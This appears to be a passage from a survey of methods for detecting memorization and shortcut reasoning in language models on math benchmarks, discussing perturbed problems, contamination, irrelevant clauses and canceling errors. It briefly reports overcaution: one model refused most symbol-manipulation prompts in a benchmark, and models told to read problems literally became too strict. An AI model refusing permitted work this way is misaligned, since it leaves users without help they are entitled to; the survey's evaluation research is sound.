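| o4-mini-high | 100.0% | 98.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |

The abstract reports average declines of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. It attributes them to models trained by reinforcement learning, but these figures are the averages for all six 7B models, including the untuned one. They also use the strict score. Here are the averages for the five tuned 7B models alone:

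| Exam | Relative drop, strict score | Relative drop, loose score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 38.5% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.6% | 14.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.4% | 10.3% |

Most of the decline therefore comes from requiring up to five correct answers instead of one, so the loose score is better for detecting recall.

Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, the untuned model, had the largest relative drop in the loose score on AMC 2023, at 38.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to contamination, which is plausible because the model came out in 2024, after the exam. If they are right, the recall came from the model's earlier training and not from the reinforcement learning that the study set out to examine.

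Comparing the two AIME exams gives a rough check for recall. The 2024 exam had a year longer to enter training data, so recall should produce a larger drop on it than on the 2025 exam. Instead, the four strongest models' loose scores fell by 2.7% to 5.5% on the 2024 exam and by 6.8% to 8.1% on the 2025 exam. Variants that are harder than their originals would explain this better than recall does.

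Some of the variants would also fail to detect a recalled procedure. In one AMC problem, Alicia and Beth live 45 miles apart and cycle towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. They meet 27 miles from Alicia's city. The template varies Alicia's speed but sets Beth's to 30 minus that number, so they always meet after an hour and a half. A model that has memorized only that the solution multiplied Alicia's speed by 1.5 will answer every variant correctly.

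Another template replaces the 4 in (y − x)² = 4y² with 4, 9, 16, 25 or 36. Because 4 is one of the options, this template can reproduce the original answer, as the one for SIXTEEN can.

### Memorizing and learning at the same time

Logic puzzles let researchers control exactly what a model has seen. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "Ann and I are the same kind." The only consistent solution is that Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Ann instead says, "Bob is a knight," they are both knights.

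Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a generator that makes such changes and checks that the solution is different. They measure memorization as

accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3. This is the number of losses divided by the total number of puzzles. The accuracy term prevents a model that solves nothing from appearing to memorize a lot.

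Ordinary slips also produce losses, so a score above zero doesn't prove memorization. Xie and colleagues therefore compared puzzles a model had trained on with new ones of the same kind. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people. Scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 for puzzles with eight people. Because the researchers chose the training puzzles, this is much better evidence of memorization than a drop on a public benchmark.

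The same models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally raised accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people, even when the training examples contained only questions and answers. After training on answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before.

During training, the memorization score rose even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. This can happen because the score is that share multiplied by the model's accuracy on the original puzzles. For example, suppose a model solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those once they are changed. Its score is 0.32. If it later solves all of them and fails half once they are changed, its score rises to 0.5, even though it has become more consistent.

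To check whether the improvement was just memory, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B only on answers that each got at least one person's identity wrong. It still got better at new puzzles, perhaps by learning from the correct parts of the answers. The stronger GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when half or fewer were wrong.

A model may recall the answer to a puzzle it has seen and still have a working method for new ones, so evidence that it recalls some answers doesn't show that it can't solve the problems.

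The memorization score can also be misleading. When the researchers changed the puzzles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama-3-8B's memorization score rose to about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new rule. If so, the models are following a familiar convention rather than recalling the answers to particular puzzles.

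### When "none of the others" is correct

Multiple-choice questions without numbers need a different kind of change. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. The original answer is no longer among the options, so a model that has memorized it cannot select it.

They tested models on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and on 950 Spanish university-entrance questions that had never been public. They used both sets in English and Spanish. These are some of the accuracies in each set's original language:

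| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: changed | Private exam: original | Private exam: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

The average relative drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the difference as a sign of contamination, since models are more likely to have seen MMLU. But if the models had never seen the private questions, remembered answers can't explain why their accuracy on those questions fell by half. At most a small part of the MMLU drop seems to depend on having seen the questions, and even that part could reflect differences in subject and difficulty between the two tests.

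The average drops were smaller in each set's original language, although the abstract says they were larger, as would be expected with contamination. On MMLU, which was written in English, the drop was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the Spanish exam, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

A more likely cause is the "none of the others" option. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose it only 9% of the time on MMLU, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Forgetting the answers can't lower a model's score below chance, so GPT-3.5-Turbo must have been avoiding the option. The researchers suggest that models learn in training that it is usually wrong. The option also requires a model to reject every other answer instead of choosing the most plausible one.

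To separate these effects, a tester could replace a wrong option with "none of the others" and leave the correct answer in place. If the model still chose correctly, the presence of the phrase alone would not be the problem. A second control could use newly written questions on which "none of the others" is correct, to measure how strongly a model avoids that option when it has no answer to recall. The study had no human comparison either, so we don't know how much harder people would find the changed questions.

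The test should work better for mathematics, where a solver can calculate the answer before looking at the options and notice that it is missing.

### New problems in the same style

Another approach is to write an entirely new benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, created GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and complexity. In May 2024 they reported that some models, especially in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 13% lower on the new set. The leading GPT and Claude models of the time showed little difference.

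Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K problems. Models with a higher likelihood tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a squared rank correlation of 0.32. This links the drops to exposure to GSM8K more directly than accuracy alone could, but it leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the rankings unexplained. They suggest other causes, such as developers training on similar problems or choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K. Like Xie and colleagues, they found that many of the models with the largest drops could still solve new problems.

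GSM1k's problems are not variants of particular GSM8K problems. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can therefore show that its overall GSM8K score is too high, but not which answers it recalled or how it solved any one problem. The comparison also depends on the two sets being equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee when people write new problems.

### Leading models from early 2026

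The renumbering results above mostly concern models from 2025 and earlier. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) covers newer ones, but it changes how the text of AIME problems looks, not the mathematics. One of its 13 changes lays the text out in a vertical snake pattern, so the model must reconstruct the question before solving it.

The average drop in accuracy was 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Much of Claude's drop probably comes from its refusal of most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. For two smaller open models, the drop was 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

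GPT-5.4's small drop shows that it can read scrambled text. The model could still be recalling answers, because the problems come from the 2024 and 2025 exams and their answers have not changed. Changing the numbers in the same problems would test this. On the AIME problems in VAR-MATH, even the strongest models of 2025 lost between 3% and 8% on the loose score.

### Training on the variants

The VAR-MATH and GeoLaux variants and the first three snapshots of the functional MATH problems are public, so later models may recall their answers too. New snapshots guard against this, but not against training on other problems made from the same template.

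Gulati and colleagues published code that generates unlimited Putnam variations. A model that trains on enough growing-spiral questions could learn to compute 5N − 2 for any N, and would then answer that question correctly in every new snapshot, even without a valid method. But the knights-and-knaves results show that training on answers alone can also produce real ability, so a model that passes after such training might have learned either a valid method or only a formula for that template. To tell which, the tester needs a similar-looking question on which the formula fails.

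## Detecting methods used where they do not apply

A farmer has 40 metres of fence and wants to enclose the largest possible rectangle. If one side is x, the other is 20 − x, and the area x(20 − x) is largest at x = 10, where it is 100 square metres. A quicker way is to assume that the best rectangle is a square, which gives sides of 10 metres and the same area.

Assuming a square gives the right answer for every length of fence, so changing the length can never expose a solver who relies on that shortcut. The shortcut works because length and width are interchangeable in this problem, so a test of it has to change that condition. If the field lies against a long straight wall, the fence only has to cover three sides, which measure x, x and 40 − 2x metres. The largest area is then 200 square metres, from a field 10 metres deep and 20 metres long. A solver who still assumes a square gets three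 sides of 13⅓ metres and an area of about 178 square metres, while one who overlooks the wall and fences all four sides of a square gets 100.

A hard perturbation is a small change in a problem's text after which the original solution method no longer works, so it stops anyone who relied on that method as a shortcut. "Hard" refers to the break in the method, but many such variants are also harder to solve, which makes the results difficult to interpret.

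### MATH-Perturb

*MATH-Perturb* applied this idea to competition mathematics. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds took problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH and wrote a simple and a hard variant of each. Each variant had to stay as close as possible to the original wording but have a different answer. A second annotator checked every answer, and the researchers reviewed all the problems on which o1-mini disagreed with the key. After these checks, 279 original problems remained, each with both variants.

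To make the original method fail, the annotators raised the degree of a polynomial so that it no longer factorized easily, removed a symmetry that had simplified the problem, or made a number too large for counting cases one by one. The models had to solve the problems without running code, because a brute-force search solves many of them.

The researchers tested 18 models, most of them from 2024. Here are six of them:

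| Model | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals, and o1-mini's score fell by 15.8 points. Most models scored about the same on the simple variants as on the originals, and o1-mini did slightly better. The abstract gives o1-mini's drop as 16.49 points, which is the difference between its scores on the simple and hard variants.

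MATH comes in two parts, one meant for training models and one for testing them. Of the 279 originals, 164 came from the training part and 115 from the test part, so the researchers could compare problems that a model had probably trained on with problems it was less likely to have seen:

| Model | Source of the problems | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | Training part | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
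| MetaMath-13B | Test part | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| o1-mini | Training part | 93.9% | 93.3% | 79.3% |
| o1-mini | Test part | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% |

MetaMath-13B, an older model, solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 6 of the 115 test problems. On the simple variants, it did about equally well on both groups, so its success on the original training problems must have come mostly from having seen them.

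By contrast, o1-mini's score on the hard variants fell by 14.6 points for training problems and 17.4 points for test problems, so its drop does not seem to depend on having seen a particular problem. The model may have learned a method from many similar problems and applied it too widely, or the hard variants may simply be harder for it.

### The round-table problem

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, and 10 of these choices are consecutive, one for each possible person in the middle. The probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

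In the hard variant, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be the second presenter, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices meet the condition. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned correctly that all three people must be sitting consecutively, but it left out the requirement that the second presenter sit in the middle and answered 1/12. The researchers ran the problem 20 times, and the model got it right in half of the runs. Only three of the ten failures repeated this mistake.

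The example also shows that the line between simple and hard perturbations can be blurred. If the three people are sitting consecutively, the chance that the middle one presents second is 1/3, and 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. The original method therefore still works with one more step. The model stopped before that step, and a solver who had never seen the original problem could have made the same mistake.

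### Separating a wrong method from a harder problem

A drop in accuracy on hard variants is weak evidence by itself that a model misapplied a method, because the annotators were instructed to write problems that required "deeper math understanding and harder problem-solving skills". A model that always chose a suitable method would probably still lose points. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticizes tests that alter problems more generally, because they report how far accuracy fell but not how the model failed.

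To study how models failed, *MATH-Perturb* focused on problems that a model solved in the original or simple form but failed in the hard one. There were 56 of these for o1-mini. After reading 20 failures, the researchers attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. They counted an error as memorization if the model kept the original assumptions, used the original technique without checking that it still applied, or answered the original question.

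If the 40% share holds for all 56 problems, these errors account for about 22 of them, or 8 points, which is half of o1-mini's drop. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from 8 cases out of 20. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so these errors could account for between 4 and 12 points.

Not all of these errors involve an unsuitable method either. One original asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy

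⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard variant replaces 4 and 2 with 9 and 3 and asks only for the smallest n. In a quarter of its runs, o1-mini correctly found the two solutions, 10 and 13, and then gave both. Its method was sound, but it had answered the question that the original asks.

A less subjective measure is how often a model gives the original problem's answer to an altered version. o1-mini did this in 9 of its 60 errors on the hard variants and in none of its 14 errors on the simple ones. Across all 18 models, it happened 215 times on the hard variants and 110 times on the simple ones. If models were only recalling a number, the two totals should be closer, since both kinds of variant stay close to the original text. The difference suggests that models often treat the hard variant as if it were the original, although a model that can't solve a harder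 problem may also be more likely to give a remembered answer.

This count misses many misapplied methods, because an old method used on new numbers usually gives a new wrong answer. In the fence problem, assuming a square gives 178, not the original 100. Researchers could catch these cases by working out the wrong answers before the test, without having to judge the model's reasoning.

The researchers also gave each model the original problem and its solution as a worked example before the hard variant. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. The researchers describe the new failures as cases where the example misled the model. But a model whose answers vary from run to run would also gain about as many problems as it lost if it took the same test twice. Without a repeat of the test that omits the example, we can't tell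 how many of the 24 losses the example caused.

A better control would keep the mathematics of the hard variant but remove its resemblance to the original. For example, the round-table variant could be rewritten with a ring of ten lamps. A red, a white and a blue bulb go into three of them at random, and the solver has to find the probability that the white bulb is next to both of the others. The answer is again 1/36. Models should do about equally badly on both versions if difficulty explains the failures, but better on the lamps if the resemblance triggers an old method. The new wording must not make the condition any clearer, so the tester should also check that people who have seen neither problem find the two versions equally hard.

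### Altered problems that are easier than the originals

A tester can also avoid the objection by making the altered problem easier. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, did this with puzzles and primary-school problems in Chinese. Seventeen annotators collected problems that leading models could solve and changed a few words in each so that the solution became completely different. They were not allowed to change only the numbers, because the researchers considered models good at handling new numbers.

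In one original problem, two cars set out from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

On 158 such pairs, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% on the original problems to 29.9% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Accuracy fell by an average of 52 percentage points across all the models tested. These were the leading models of early 2025. The ones that reasoned at length did no better on the altered problems than some that didn't.

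The models may have missed that the cars never meet, which harder mathematics can't explain, because they took the change for a typing error and answered the question they thought the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. The average drop shrank and o1 improved from 29.9% to 41.0%, so the models had probably been correcting some supposed errors. But most of the drop remained, at 47 points.

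*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a similar habit, called reasoning rigidity, in which a model that can follow an unusual instruction still returns to a familiar line of reasoning.

Translating a problem can also make it ambiguous. In Yan and colleagues' English version, the cars travel in "opposite directions", which is also true of two cars driving towards each other. The Chinese phrase means that they drive away from each other, so this flaw doesn't affect the main results, but an English test with the same wording would count a sensible answer as wrong.

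In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and compared them with people. They changed 30 well-known riddles slightly to remove the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

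Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In contrast, 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Since people found the altered riddles much easier, difficulty is not a good explanation for the models' drop. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had invented an unnecessary trick.

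Another result links these errors to memory. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Memory therefore seems to have helped with the original and hurt with the altered version. General weakness would not produce this pattern.

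People mostly gave the plain answer to the altered riddle even though it still ends by asking how this is possible, which suggests that there is a trick to find. That wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain the models' mistakes. A more serious limitation is that the study only shows what these models do when they answer quickly, because none used its extended reasoning mode and the instructions asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models also differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped looking for a trick when there was none, while every other model invented one in more than a third of its answers to the altered riddles. The result shows that leading models of early 2026 could still misapply a familiar approach, but because the study used riddles and not mathematics, it doesn't show how often they do so on competition problems.

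### Using every number in the question

School word problems rarely contain numbers that the solution doesn't need. A solver can therefore do well by finding an operation for every number in the text. This shortcut still works when the numbers in an ordinary problem are changed, so exposing it requires a problem that includes an irrelevant number.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made such a test in 2024 by adding a clause to the GSM-Symbolic templates. They called it GSM-NoOp because the clause requires no operation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

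Here are some of the average scores with and without the extra clause:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Changing the numbers had hardly affected GPT-4o, but adding the extra clause lowered its score by almost 32 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding what the statements mean. In a later conversation reproduced in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's o3 tried to use the numbers in an inserted sentence instead of ignoring them.

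The other explanation is that the clause makes the question ambiguous. A reader who is told that five kiwis were small may reasonably assume that the detail matters. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* points out that adding irrelevant information can change what a question seems to mean.

The printed examples vary in how clearly the models' answers are wrong. One gives the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, if prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is clearly wrong because the question says "now". Another asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. That is also wrong on a literal reading, but the words "if we plan to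 donate" give the solver some reason to think the donation should count.

Mirzadeh and colleagues first tried to help the models by showing each one eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. They expected these examples to make it clear that the new information was irrelevant, but most of the models they plotted did not recover. The examples may equally have encouraged the shortcut of using every number, since their questions had no spare numbers to ignore. A second experiment is more informative because its eight solved questions did contain irrelevant clauses. Llama-3-8B did no better with these examples and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation for those two small models.

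### A replication with audited clauses

A 2026 replication tested the ambiguity explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original GSM-NoOp questions were never released, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. Before any filtering, the drop in accuracy was close to the original study's.

They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was irrelevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as irrelevant. One of these was about a discount on purchases larger than the one in the question. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause in which a review had reclassified three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. On the 117 questions with accepted clauses, accuracy was only 0 to 2 points lower than without the clauses, and none of these drops was statistically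 distinguishable from zero.

With 117 questions and an accuracy near 95%, chance alone moves a score by about 2 points, so the filtered set can't rule out a small effect. But it does rule out a drop close to GPT-4o's original 32 points, at least for clauses of this kind. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so improvement since 2024 can't explain its different result.

How much we can conclude from this about the original test depends on the filter. A second auditor, Claude Opus, accepted 36% of the clauses, and the two auditors agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so the finding does not depend on exactly which clauses are accepted.

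The result may still depend on using language models as auditors. If such models tend to treat any extra detail as relevant, they will label a clause ambiguous in the same cases where it would mislead other models. The filter would then remove questions that expose genuine mistakes along with the unfair ones, leaving only easy questions. The new clauses may also differ from the originals, and nobody outside the original team can check whether they do.

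Asking people to solve the questions would avoid this circularity. If most people answer 190 to the kiwi question, then 185 is a mistake, even if an auditor calls the clause ambiguous. If many people also answer 185, the question is a poor test. For now, the replication gives good reason not to attribute the whole drop on GSM-NoOp to failures of reasoning, but we can't use it to measure how much of the drop they caused.

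### Changed rules of arithmetic

Ordinary arithmetic is itself a method that works in almost every problem a model has seen. *MatheMagic*, the 2025 benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic, applies one of nine transformations to calculations from GSM8K. Some are simple, such as adding 5 to every result. In others, + means multiplication, or the digits of every number are reversed.

A model can learn the new rule in two ways. It may see only solved examples and have to infer the rule, or it may also receive a description of the rule in words. These are some of the results:

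| Model | 512 examples, no description | Description, no examples | Description and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |

A failure in the first column could mean that the model never found the rule, so it is only weak evidence that the model is using the old method where it doesn't apply. Such misuse is much more likely if the model has a description of the rule and still gives the ordinary answer.

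The researchers also sorted Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers into those that would be correct in ordinary arithmetic and those that are wrong under both sets of rules. With more examples, the first kind generally became rarer and the second more common, which means the model's errors came increasingly from misapplying the new rule. An accuracy score would not distinguish the two kinds of error.

The choice of numbers matters here too, because the ordinary answer is also correct under the new rules for about 20% of the questions, and a solver who ignored the rules would pass those. Under one rule, the solver swaps two digits in the question, does the calculation and swaps them back in the result. In the researchers' example, swapping 1 and 2 turns 123 + 10 into 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping back gives 133, which is also the ordinary answer.

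Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained specially for mathematics, scored 20.4% with 64 examples, about what a model would score if it used only ordinary arithmetic. The general version of the same size scored 34.7%. On the rule that rotates the digits of each number, Qwen2.5-72B did worse with a description of the rule than without one, because many rotations leave the number unchanged and the ordinary answer is then correct. Given the description, the model may have changed answers that should have stayed the same.

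Some of the rules are also unclear. A sample prompt for swapping 1 and 7 gives 10 × 3 = 210, which swaps the digits in the question but not in the result. The rule requires both, which would give 270. Several rules can also fit the same examples, and the researchers acknowledge that more than one answer may therefore be valid. They had no human results for comparison, so we don't know how well a careful person would do.

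### Problems made unsolvable

The most drastic way to make a method fail is to make the problem unanswerable. Suppose a car drives part of a journey at 40 km/h and the rest at 60 km/h, and the question asks for its average speed. A valid method requires the time spent at each speed, so it can't produce a number. Taking the plain mean of the speeds doesn't require the times and still gives 50. Leaving out the times therefore exposes the plain mean as invalid in a way that changing the speeds could not.

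Models have often answered such questions anyway. Yan and colleagues included 32 text problems with no solution, such as finding a ball of different weight with an inaccurate balance. Several leading models of early 2025 identified few of them as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 identified fewer than 10%.

Answering an unsolvable problem is not always a sign of a bad method, because the solver may have filled the gap with a reasonable assumption. For example, the statement "If the two parts took equally long, the average speed is 50 km/h" is correct. A grader who looks only for the number 50 will treat it the same as an answer from a solver who didn't notice that anything was missing.

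*FlowEdit* (2026) argues that most problems with contradictory conditions have several answers, one for each set of conditions that fit together. For example, a problem might ask for the area of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 5 and a perimeter of 20, although those sides give a perimeter of 16. Ignoring the perimeter gives an area of 15, ignoring the 5 gives 3 × 7 = 21, and ignoring the 3 gives 5 × 5 = 25. A model that points out the conflict and lists these possibilities has understood the problem better than one that only replies "no solution". A model that answers 15 without comment may have multiplied the sides without noticing the conflict, or may have noticed it and ignored the perimeter.

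The grading rules in *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, partly address this problem. Its unanswerable questions come from submissions that reviewers rejected for logical flaws or missing assumptions. To get credit, a model has to state that the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a brief explanation. It gets no credit for giving a specific answer as though the question were sound, or for refusing without engaging with the mathematics.

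That last rule matters because a model can score well on unsolvable problems by rejecting every problem. Yan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models to follow the literal meaning of each problem. Gemini 2.0 Pro improved from 20.9% to 31.9% on the altered problems but fell from 81.9% to 44.4% on the originals. They found that models had often become too strict, for example by questioning the definition of "fairness" when asked whether a game was fair. A test of unsolvable variants should therefore include solvable ones that look just as suspicious, and use the same instructions for both. For the car problem, the solvable variant could state that the two parts of the journey took equally long. A model that answers 50 to this variant and asks for the times in the unsolvable one is using its method only where it applies.

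## Detecting errors that cancel or never reach the answer

A solver can also choose a suitable method, make a mistake in carrying it out, and still give the right answer. Whether new numbers expose the mistake depends on why it left the answer unchanged:

- **It cancels only for particular numbers.** A solver adds up the cost of 5 apples at 40 cents and 5 pears at 60 cents but mixes up the prices. The total is $5.00 either way. With 7 pears, the correct total is $6.20 and the solver gets $5.80, so renumbering exposes the mistake.
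- **It cancels for all numbers.** To solve 12 − x = 5, a solver subtracts 12 from both sides but loses the minus sign in front of x, writing x = 5 − 12. The solver then gets the sign of the subtraction wrong too, and arrives at 7, which is correct. The same two sign errors cancel whatever the numbers are. The equation 12 + x = 5 exposes one of them, because it has no minus sign to lose. The correct answer is −7, and the solver still gets 7.
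- **The last step removes it.** A solver finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|. Mang and colleagues classed such cases as outcome irrelevance. New numbers don't help here either, but asking for x does.

Rounding can remove a mistake in the same way as an absolute value, and a template can make this happen in every variant.

### A page count that is always one short

Maya reads from the start of page 15 to the end of page 74 in 6 days. How many pages a day does she read?

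She reads 74 − 15 + 1 = 60 pages, or 10 a day. A solver who forgets to count both end pages gets 74 − 15 = 59. Dividing by 6 then gives 9.83, which the solver rounds to 10 if they expect a whole number.

Suppose a variant has Maya finish on page 80. The correct count is 66 pages, or 11 a day. The solver counts 65, gets 10.83 and rounds to 11.

Rounding will keep hiding this off-by-one error if the template requires whole-number answers. Suppose Maya reads k pages a day for d days, so the correct count is kd. The solver's count is kd − 1, and dividing by d gives k − 1/d, which rounds to k whenever d is greater than 2. A template with 3 to 10 days could produce thousands of variants without exposing the mistake. The mistake stays hidden because of the divisibility conditions that template writers add to keep problems sensible.

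Here is what the two counts give on several versions of the problem:

| Question | Correct count | One page short |
|---|---|---|
| Original: pages 15 to 74 in 6 days, pages a day? | 10 | 9.83, rounds to 10 |
| Pages 15 to 80 in 6 days, pages a day? | 11 | 10.83, rounds to 11 |
| Pages 15 to 77 in 6 days, exact average? | 10.5 | 10.33 |
| Pages 15 to 74, total pages? | 60 | 59 |
| Starts on page 15, 10 pages a day for 6 days, last page? | 74 | 75 |
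| Pages 15 to 74 at 10 pages a day, how many days? | 6 | 5.9, rounds to 6 |

Even without the whole-number condition, rounding to the nearest whole page can hide the mistake. With 6 days, the correct and mistaken counts lead to different rounded answers for only one in six possible last pages. Ten random variants would all fail to reveal the mistake about 16% of the time.

### Four changes to the question

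The table suggests a procedure for writing variants that expose such mistakes:

1. Ask for an intermediate quantity, such as the total number of pages. A solver may count more carefully when the count is the whole question, so it is better to ask for the total and the daily average together.
2. Reverse the question, giving the old answer and asking for one of the old inputs. The choice of input matters. Asking for the last page exposes the miscount, but asking for the number of days brings back the division and the rounding that hid it.
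3. Remove rounding and absolute values. Ask for an exact average, or for a number with its sign.
4. Make a mistake in each step change the result by a different amount.

For the last of these, suppose Maya also reads pages 20 to 49 of a second book (30 pages). If the question is how many more pages she read of the first book, a solver who counts one page too few for each book still gets the right answer, whatever the page numbers, because 60 − 30 and 59 − 29 are both 30. Suppose instead that the question is how many points she earns, at 3 points for each page of the first book and 2 for each page of the second. The correct total is 240. A solver who is one page short on the first book gets 237, on the second 238, and on both 235, so a tester can tell from the answer which count was wrong. With 100 points and 1 point per page instead, the correct total is 6,030, and a tester can read both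 page counts directly from the total.

### Counting the mistakes that survive

No published study seems to have measured how often variants expose mistakes that cancel. The closest evidence is a count of the mistakes themselves. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, which generates artificial word problems and records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check a solution line by line. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

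The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid solution. At 23 operations, more than in any training problem, the share was 31.6% (750 of 2,376).

In 352 of those 750 solutions, the checking program could not parse the text, so some of the faults may be slips of notation. In 377 others, the text was well formed but a step used the wrong quantity. The researchers sorted these cases by how the answer survived. Adding up their counts for the five levels they report gives 1,159 cases:

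| Why the answer was still right | Cases |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity, or the step's result, had the right value | 752 |
| The solution later multiplied the wrong value by zero | 348 |
| The wrong value reached the answer without changing it | 50 |
| The solution never used the wrong value again | 9 |

The first two rows make up 95% of the cases, and new numbers would not expose some of these errors, even though they look like coincidences. In one printed example, the model multiplies a wrong quantity by the number of mitral valves in each cheetah, which the problem sets equal to the number of cells in the Great Victoria Desert. The problem never puts anything in that desert, so the product is zero whatever the wrong quantity is. Changing the only two numbers in the text, 11 and 12, could not expose the mistake. A tester would have to add a sentence that puts some cells in the desert.

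A problem can also state that two quantities are equal. In one such problem, the checker would reject a step that used one quantity in place of the other, even though the swap could never change the answer.

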